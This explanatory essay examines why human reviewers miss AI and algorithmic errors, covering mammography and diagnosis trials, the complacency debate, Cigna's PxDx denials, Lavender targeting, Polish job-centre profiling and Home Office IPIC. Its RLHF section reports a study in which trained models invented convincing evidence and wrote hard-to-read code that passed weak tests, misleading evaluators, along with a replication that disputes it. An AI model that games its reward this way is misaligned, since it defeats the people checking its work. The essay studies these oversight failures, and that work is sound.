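When developers improve an AI system, its errors become rarer, and reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. Using the best criterion for each error rate, she would catch 84% of the errors when half of the AI's outputs are wrong, 32% when 5% are wrong, and only 10% when 1% are wrong. Her skill is the same in all three cases, but when errors are rare, most of her suspicions would be false alarms, so she makes fewer mistakes by dismissing all but the strongest. A clinic that considers a missed error much worse than a wasted check would want her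 to object more readily.

The more accurate AI still lets fewer errors reach patients, even though this reviewer's checks have become almost worthless. Among 1,000 outputs, a 5% error rate leaves 50 errors, of which she catches 16 and misses 34. A 1% error rate leaves ten, of which she catches one and misses nine. More errors get through only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. For example, if the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but reviewers relax and miss 60% of the errors instead of 20%, the number that get through rises from 10 to 12 per 1,000 outputs.

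The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, which would lower the reviewer's sensitivity. Developers tend to find and remove obvious failures first, because testers and users notice them. An invented physical examination in a telephone consultation is fairly easy to fix once somebody reports it, but a believable, wrong reason for a correct dose change may go uncorrected for a long time, because only a reader who opens the record will see that it is wrong. The search experiments did not test this, because their targets looked the same whether they were rare or common.

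### Radiologists and a made-up AI

The clearest measurement of how strongly wrong advice affects medical experts comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each image the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports these shares of correct ratings:

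| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. The benefit showed only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those images wrong.

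Every group departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so none simply copied the system. If the percentages in the middle column hold for the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of all 40 correctly and the very experienced about 71%. Adopting every suggestion would have given 70%. The inexperienced radiologists fell below that because they followed most of the incorrect suggestions and departed from some of the correct ones.

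These figures probably do not carry over to a real screening programme. The made-up AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 images, far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. It is hard to say whether the high error rate made radiologists more or less likely to defer to the AI. Those who saw several obvious mistakes may have been more suspicious of it than they would be of a system that errs once in a hundred images. If so, the experiment understates how readily people defer.

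A more serious problem is that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, which they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been difficult ones that many radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The drop from about 80% to 20% is so large that this probably does not explain all of it, but how much of it the AI caused is uncertain.

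The effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. People who are unsure of their own answer seem to give weight to any adviser they consider competent.

### Cancers that the AI did not flag

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers were less likely to look at these cancers, and looked for a shorter time when they did.

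These are omission errors, and the eye-tracking data suggest they happened because readers treated unmarked regions as needing less attention, as complacency would predict. But the study had only ten readers and a test set deliberately filled with AI errors.

The Swedish MASAI screening trial, which Sánchez considers among the strongest evidence in the field, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Its sensitivity was also higher, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. Readers may still have become complacent and missed cancers that the AI failed to mark, but any such losses were smaller than the gains from cancers it helped them find. The main danger in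 practice may therefore come from systems that are less accurate than their users believe.

Routine use of AI might also make people worse at detecting problems without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. But if AI use did contribute to it, reviewers who have long relied on an AI may be less able to judge its outputs independently, even when they decide to check them.

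### Physicians who had learned about AI errors

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote about aircraft and industrial automation, which left open whether doctors trained specifically in the weaknesses of language models would do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered the capabilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions or ignore them. One group received unmodified suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

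Physicians who received the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, with an average score of 73.3% compared with 84.9% in the other group, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter also reports a reduction of 14 percentage points, which presumably comes from a statistical adjustment, since the two averages differ by 11.6. If the averages cover all six cases, and the flawed suggestions did not affect scores on the three cases without errors, the physicians who received them scored about 23 points lower on the three cases with errors.

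The physicians in the trial still showed a good deal of automation bias after 20 hours of training, even though they were completely free to ignore the AI. Three of the six suggestions were flawed, an extraordinary error rate that an alert reader might have been expected to notice. The trial cannot show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

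Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians using it must have missed much that was correct. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

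Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could account for much of this. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds by looking at that spot. A physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one. When checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, people often judge the advice by a general impression of how good it is, so they can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the trials better than the idea that doctors trust machines too much.

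### Complacency or sensible attention?

If checking takes a lot of time or effort and errors are rare, skipping some checks may be the right thing to do. Moray and Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to monitor can look at each only now and then, and should look least often at those that rarely go wrong. Even a person who follows the best possible schedule will miss failures that occur between looks, so missed failures cannot prove complacency. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that people look less often.

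If the doctor with forty summaries has time to check only eight against the full record, and can't tell which ones are suspect, she will catch on average a fifth of the errors that only the record can reveal. That 20% detection rate is low, but nobody in her position could expect to do better. A doctor who has time to check all forty but checks only eight has the same detection rate and much less excuse for it.

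The flight experiment fits this argument fairly well. Participants caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do, and fewer when they also had to steer and manage fuel, as sensible people with limited attention would. The argument can also explain the difference between constant and varying reliability, because someone who doesn't know how well the automation is currently working has good reason to check it more often. A detection rate of 33% does seem low for people whose only job with the automation was to catch its failures, but this is only an impression without an ideal checking schedule to compare it with.

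Dekker and Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a label that explains nothing. If an investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has described the same event twice. The claim also can't be refuted, since any missed warning would confirm it. Because the word sounds like a finding, an organisation may stop investigating before it considers whether the crew had too much to do or a badly placed display.

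Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that trust in automation, mental workload and awareness of the situation are concepts that researchers can define and measure separately from the outcome, and use to predict how people will perform. An experimenter can avoid the circularity by observing how often people check before anything goes wrong. But measuring complacency does not by itself explain it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, acknowledges that psychologists knew well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it but had no strong theory of it.

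The spacecraft experiments come closest to meeting both objections. Their designers knew which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, so they could count the readings that participants skipped, whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. The counts show that participants checked too little to be certain. They don't show that participants checked less than they should have, because complete verification takes time away from other tasks.

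Researchers would get better evidence by changing the conditions and watching how reviewers respond. Reviewers who allocate their attention sensibly should check more when the AI becomes less reliable, when a mistake would do more harm, when checking becomes quicker or when they have time to spare. Complacent reviewers would check about as much as before, or adapt only after a serious error. An experimenter could test this with the metformin summaries by recording who opens the full record, making the AI less reliable halfway through without telling the doctors, and giving some of them a free half-hour. It would be hard to use Moray and Inagaki's argument to defend a doctor who has the half-hour, knows that the source is one click away and still opens nothing.

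To divide their attention sensibly, reviewers also need to know roughly how often the system fails, and they may have no way to find out. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it in one hospital network, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen these alerts one patient at a time and could not see the overall pattern. A reviewer who rarely checks outputs is in a similar position, because she has little evidence for judging how many she should check.

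A checking schedule that makes sense for the reviewer may be bad for the people who depend on her. Each check takes up her time and delays her other work, while a missed error mostly harms the patient. A doctor whose employer counts finished summaries but not missed errors is responding reasonably to that incentive when she stops opening the records.

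## How much time do reviewers get in practice?

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, counted the reviews its doctors finished and sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared claims. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

That figure comes from internal company documents. The evidence for three other well-known cases comes from unnamed military officers, a ministry's statistics and freedom of information requests, so its quality varies a good deal. Reviewers also took so little time for different reasons, and more time would have helped more in some cases than in others.

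### Cigna: fifty claims in ten seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler than a learned AI model. It compares the codes on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, and denies payment if they do not match. In many states a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

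Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. ProPublica does not explain how the average was measured, but the number of denials also suggests that reviews were very short. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

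Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews this short. Rejecting a claim in the usual way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor reviewing it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, probably less than a proper review of each claim would have cost.

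Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received their care by the time of review. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Muney, who considered individual reviews inefficient, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

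One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. The second doctor's letter referred to the records, so a lack of information does not explain that decision. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would rarely have learned of their mistakes.

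Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as the reporters described it, raised "some red flags". Later in 2023, two Cigna members sued in federal court in California over denied claims for an ultrasound and a vitamin D test. According to HealthLeaders, their complaint alleges that PxDx let doctors reject claims "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time" and bypass the individual review the law requires. Those batches would be far larger than the 50 the former doctor described.

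### Lavender: about twenty seconds

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and so as potential bombing targets. Officers had to authorise each target. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source says they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man. The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen the person or to look at the underlying intelligence.

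This evidence is weaker than that on Cigna because it rests on people's memories rather than documents. The Conversation notes that +972 interviewed six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence and that The Guardian based its report on the same people, so the second report does not independently confirm the first. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said that a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", but B. may be the officer who mentioned 20 seconds. B. also described checks that officers made "at first". If they later dropped those checks, their reviews became more superficial, much as one would expect from research on complacency.

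The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the system's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The two accounts could both be true, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the decision. They disagree about what the officer examined. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. If the officers' account is accurate, the army replaced that assessment with a check of the person's sex.

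Checking only that a target was male could catch very few of Lavender's mistakes. The Inquirer reports +972's finding that about 10% of the system's targets were errors, such as a person who had the same name as a Hamas member or who had inherited a phone number. A man with the same name as a militant would pass the check even if an officer spent ten minutes on it. To catch the error, the officer would have to compare the man's identity with the underlying intelligence, which the army reportedly did not require.

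### Poland: one change in 170

Polish job centres began using a profiling tool in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, according to how close they supposedly were to finding work. Like PxDx, the tool followed fixed rules. It scored 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 from an interview with a counsellor. People in the lowest group, about a third of the total, could not use most of the job centres' programmes, and nobody could appeal against the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the government had intended the tool to advise staff, who would make the final decision.

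Counsellors changed the tool's classification in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to ministry statistics cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They evidently knew they could, because 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

Counsellors who changed the tool's classification had to type a justification, while accepting it took no extra work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one reason counsellors were reluctant to make changes, because writing took time and the ministry could inspect the justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

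Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. In December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. The question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, which only the counsellor could see. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

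These figures describe the interview and do not show how long counsellors thought about the tool's result. The 0.58% also understates how much counsellors influenced the outcome. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only obstacle was having no address, and a lack of self-presentation skills for one with poor hygiene. Such choices could change the score without counting as an override. A counsellor who knew roughly how the scoring worked could have steered the result towards the group she preferred without having to justify it.

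Trust in the tool does not explain the low override rate well. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective alternative to staff's subjective judgement, which may be why it made results laborious to override. But it also told counsellors they could change a classification when someone's attitude did not match their answers.

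Poland abandoned profiling in 2019. The state audit office had found the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The court's objection would have applied however long counsellors spent on each result.

### The Home Office: explaining only a rejection

Britain's immigration ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Eastern Eye dates its introduction to 2019–2020. IPIC recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement actions and ranks them by priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Training materials mention deportations, immigration bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

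Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject the tool's recommendation, but not why they accept it. The group obtained the documents behind this finding after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the data protection regulator. It argues that officials with targets to meet and a backlog of cases will be tempted to accept recommendations without examining them. It gives no figures for how long reviews take or how often officials reject a recommendation, so its argument rests on the tool's design.

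The Home Office rejects this criticism. In a reply quoted by the ICO (the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator), it says that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. The department also describes IPIC as "not trained", which suggests that the tool, like PxDx, applies rules that people wrote.

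Even without such targets, a workload can limit how many recommendations an official has time to reject. Suppose an official has four hours for 60 recommendations. Checking each one takes three and a half minutes, and explaining a rejection takes another five. The checks take 210 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes, enough to explain six rejections. If ten recommendations are wrong, she needs 20 more minutes. She can work late, skip about six checks or accept four recommendations she believes are wrong.

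Because rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, hurried reviewers will also tend to accept bad recommendations rather than reject good ones, even if they don't particularly trust the tool. An official who has not looked at a case can accept the recommendation at once, but she would have to make up a reason to reject it. An experiment in which accepting and rejecting are equally easy would miss this effect.

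When officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, managers can learn where the tool goes wrong, and officials may be less likely to reject recommendations out of prejudice or on a whim. Requiring a reason for each acceptance as well would take a lot of time. If six of the 60 recommendations are wrong, spending one minute explaining each of the other 54 acceptances would take almost an hour of the official's four. A manager could instead count the time for explaining rejections as part of the workload and plan for more rejections than usual, so that an official who finds ten errors has time to report them all.

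Privacy International also objects that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. The effect of this rule is harder to judge. An unsure official might prefer to reject a recommendation, since she could still change her mind later. But the rule also gives officials more time to reverse rejections, while an official who realises too late that she accepted a bad recommendation cannot take it back. Which effect is stronger depends on how often officials return to old cases and who asks them to.

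Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the complaint the group filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It concerns the Home Office's use of personal data in IPIC and in a second tool, which deals with electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office could be banned from unlawfully using such algorithms to recommend whether to deport people. The government still insists that an official reviews every recommendation.

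### Would more time have helped?

Research on automation bias mainly attributes superficial reviews to the reviewer's psychology. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, argues that this neglects the conditions in which people work, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well staff can oversee an algorithm. The other three cases support that argument. At Cigna, doctors signed off on batches of claims without seeing any patient records, so even a reviewer with no automation bias would have struggled to review the claims critically.

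Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim without seeing the patient's file, so doubling their time would not have made the reviews critical. Monthly scorecards probably encouraged speed, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna set a quota. The main cause was Cigna's decision to build a process without individual reviews, because they cost too much for small claims. The alternatives were to pay for critical reviews or go back to paying the claims.

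More time would also have done little to help Lavender's targets as long as the army asked officers only to confirm that a target was male. Lavender's choice stood by default, and the officers had no duty to look for evidence against it.

More time would have helped Polish counsellors most directly, because they already met each person face to face and could ask about anything the tool had missed. With half the caseload, they could have asked each question properly and written a justification when the result seemed wrong. Some might still have accepted bad classifications because they feared their supervisors.

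At the Home Office, the effect of extra time would depend on how managers used it. If they filled it with more cases, officials would still save time by accepting. The Home Office says it has no targets for acceptances and rejections, but Privacy International's concern about targets could still be valid, because managers can require a certain number of finished cases regardless of outcome. Such a target would lead to more acceptances because accepting is faster.

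### What seconds per item can prove

A 1.2-second denial, like an eight-second approval of the metformin summary, cannot have included a look at the patient's file. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, Cigna's doctors may have rushed through most claims and studied a few with care, but only a few. If a proper review takes five minutes, the 100 hours they spent on 300,000 claims would have been enough for 1,200 of them, or 0.4%, with no time left for the rest. Anyone who knows how many items people reviewed and how many hours they spent can do the same calculation for other work, such as rating chatbot answers for pay or approving AI-written code.

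Short review times don't prove that the decisions were wrong. Muney said that PxDx identified only claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and some of the 300,000 denials were surely correct under the patients' plans. Van Terheyden's was not, but one successful appeal is weak evidence about the others, and the few patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases or the most persistence. To find out how many denials were wrong, somebody would have to review a random sample of them against the full records. If nearly all were correct, the 1.2 seconds would still show that the doctors had added nothing, but patients would have lost little as a result.

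A short review can also be reasonable when someone has sorted the cases beforehand. Suppose a nurse has read each file, set aside every claim with unusual circumstances and put the remaining 50 in a batch because they are all for the same uncovered test. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking a sample of the nurse's work, and then signs the batch in ten seconds, has made a decision about the whole group. Timing only the signature would give 0.2 seconds per claim and leave out the sorting and checking that justified it.

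Matching claims to Cigna's PxDx list by their codes does not account for patients' circumstances. Two patients can have the same codes but different reasons for needing a test, and only their files would show the difference. Cigna could argue that its doctors' medical judgement went into the list, and that applying it to thousands of claims required no further judgement. This is a fair defence of using a list, but a poor one of the doctors' signatures. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A nurse usually screened claims before they reached a doctor, but Muney said that no nurse looked at PxDx claims.

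Work done before the review could matter more in the Polish case. A counsellor who has just interviewed someone for five minutes may already have a firm opinion about which group the person belongs in, and can compare it with the tool's result in a second or two. Timing only her final click would make a well-informed decision look superficial. For the officers who approved Lavender's targets, 20 seconds might have been enough for a last check if an analyst had already examined the intelligence and confirmed the person's identity. The reported 10% error rate suggests that such confirmation was missing or unreliable.

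Override rates have a similar weakness. A rate of 0.58% would be about right if the Polish tool had misclassified roughly one person in 170 and counsellors had found nearly all of those errors. The complaints from job centres make this unlikely, but they are not enough to establish the true error rate. Experienced counsellors could have estimated it by interviewing a random sample of unemployed people at length, without seeing the tool's classifications, and then comparing their own classifications with the tool's. This would have been difficult, because the ministry never defined "employment potential" apart from the score, and two careful counsellors might have disagreed about the same person.

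## What happens when hurried judgements are used to train AI?

When a developer trains a language model on people's judgements, an error those people miss can make the model more likely to produce similar errors for everyone who uses it. By contrast, when a doctor misses an error in one patient's summary, the harm is usually limited to that patient.

### From ratings to rewards

Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

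1. People called raters compare two answers to the same question, or grade a single answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second AI model that predicts the raters' judgements, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The language model writes a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

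In the third step, nobody checks whether an answer is true, and the reward model can favour true answers only to the extent that the raters did.

Suppose 100 raters compare two drafts of the metformin summary. Draft A correctly says that the dose went up because the patient tolerated the drug, and draft B blames worsening control. Only the full record shows which is right. Ten raters find time to open it, and they choose A. Of the other 90, 60% choose B because its reason sounds more medical, so B wins by 54 votes to 46. Reward models commonly turn such votes into scores with this formula, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two drafts:

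$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

To match the votes, the reward model has to score B about 0.16 higher than A, so training favours the invented reason. If 50 of the raters had time to open the record, A would win 70 to 30 and score about 0.85 higher than B. The two drafts would tie if one in six raters checked the record.

Raters who choose at random do less damage than raters who share a preference for the wrong draft. Random votes shrink the difference between the scores but leave the same draft ahead. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A few such people among hundreds would barely change the scores, but a short time limit affects nearly every rater in the same direction.

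### More approval, no more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. The study used two small models from 2023, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters. Both are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They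 could run the program and write tests for it.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

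Training barely improved the models' true accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
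| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

Evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained version, 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt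 at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

The experiment does not show that hurried ratings caused any of this. The evaluators who judged the finished models had time limits, but the people who had rated the arguments in the first row did not. Wen and colleagues also never varied the limits, so it is unknown how many of the wrong answers the evaluators would have caught with an hour each. The results do suggest that rewarding a model for something that only partly tracks the truth can make its errors harder to find in a few minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

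### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code behind the reading task. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and an analysis with GPT-4o suggested that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received no passage at all, so they had no way to determine whether an answer was correct. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

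Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. This last result suggests that the original model or prompt contributed to the original pattern, which they attribute entirely to the missing text.

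The original paper's first author defended the design to Chandna and colleagues by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. The team replies that those judges had other help in working out who was right. It also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

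This criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators had the passages in front of them and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. Three minutes was not enough time for them to catch those answers, whatever had produced them.

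Because the passages were missing, the experiment also accidentally simulated extreme time pressure. A reward model without the passage, like a rater who has no time to open it, can score only how good the argument sounds. The rerun shows that even an imperfect reward can improve accuracy when the language model has the information it needs and true answers tend to score well. Hurried ratings are therefore most dangerous on questions where raters don't have enough time to tell a true answer from a false but plausible one. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they note that it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

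### How many minutes raters get

Some of Google's raters had no more time than Wen's evaluators. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, drew on internal documents and interviews with contract workers. It reported deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Workers earned as little as $14 an hour and judged answers on subjects ranging from state laws to doses of medication. Under the guidelines, they were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

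Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for the contractor Appen, warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged workers who took too long. Google disputed this and said its suppliers, as the employers, set working conditions. It also said some workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that ratings did not directly affect Bard's output. Ratings could still affect the output indirectly, through a reward model or by helping developers choose which version of a chatbot to release.

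In December 2024, lack of time became a bigger problem for some raters. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told raters at the contractor GlobalLogic to stop skipping questions outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. This is a reasonable answer if the developer keeps those ratings separate from accuracy ratings. If it combines them, a well-formatted wrong answer can earn a good score from someone who would have needed an hour to find the mistake.

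Time limits can also shrink during a project. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who rated outputs for a leading AI laboratory through an agency. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. Even without a timer, payment per task gives raters a reason to hurry. The Pulitzer Center reports that the platform Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task rather than by the hour. At $5 a task, for example, a rater earns $60 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $20 by spending fifteen. Mindrift's accuracy condition discourages careless work only if someone checks the work well enough to notice the mistakes.

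Cox reports that the people who check the work of OpenAI's contractors treat very quick completion as one sign that a rater has used AI, which the rules forbid. Mercor, an agency that employs some of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. But a minimum time would not guarantee better ratings, because a rater can let an AI choose the answer and wait before submitting it.

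### Can developers do without the extra minutes?

Collecting several ratings of each answer helps when raters make different mistakes. If half of the raters check the metformin record, as in the example above, each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the correct draft, and a majority of five independent raters will choose it 84% of the time. If only a tenth check, each has a 46% chance, and a majority of five will be right 43% of the time. A majority of 101 will be right only about 21% of the time. Using five raters for three minutes each also takes as much rater time as using one for fifteen. If opening the record and finding the test takes ten minutes, only the single rater has time to do it.

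The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, in which reliable comparisons of AI models generally needed more than ten raters per example, rather than the usual three to five. The research concerns benchmarks on questions such as offensiveness, where people can reasonably disagree. Adding raters gives a better picture of their opinions, but it does not supply facts that none of them had time to look up.

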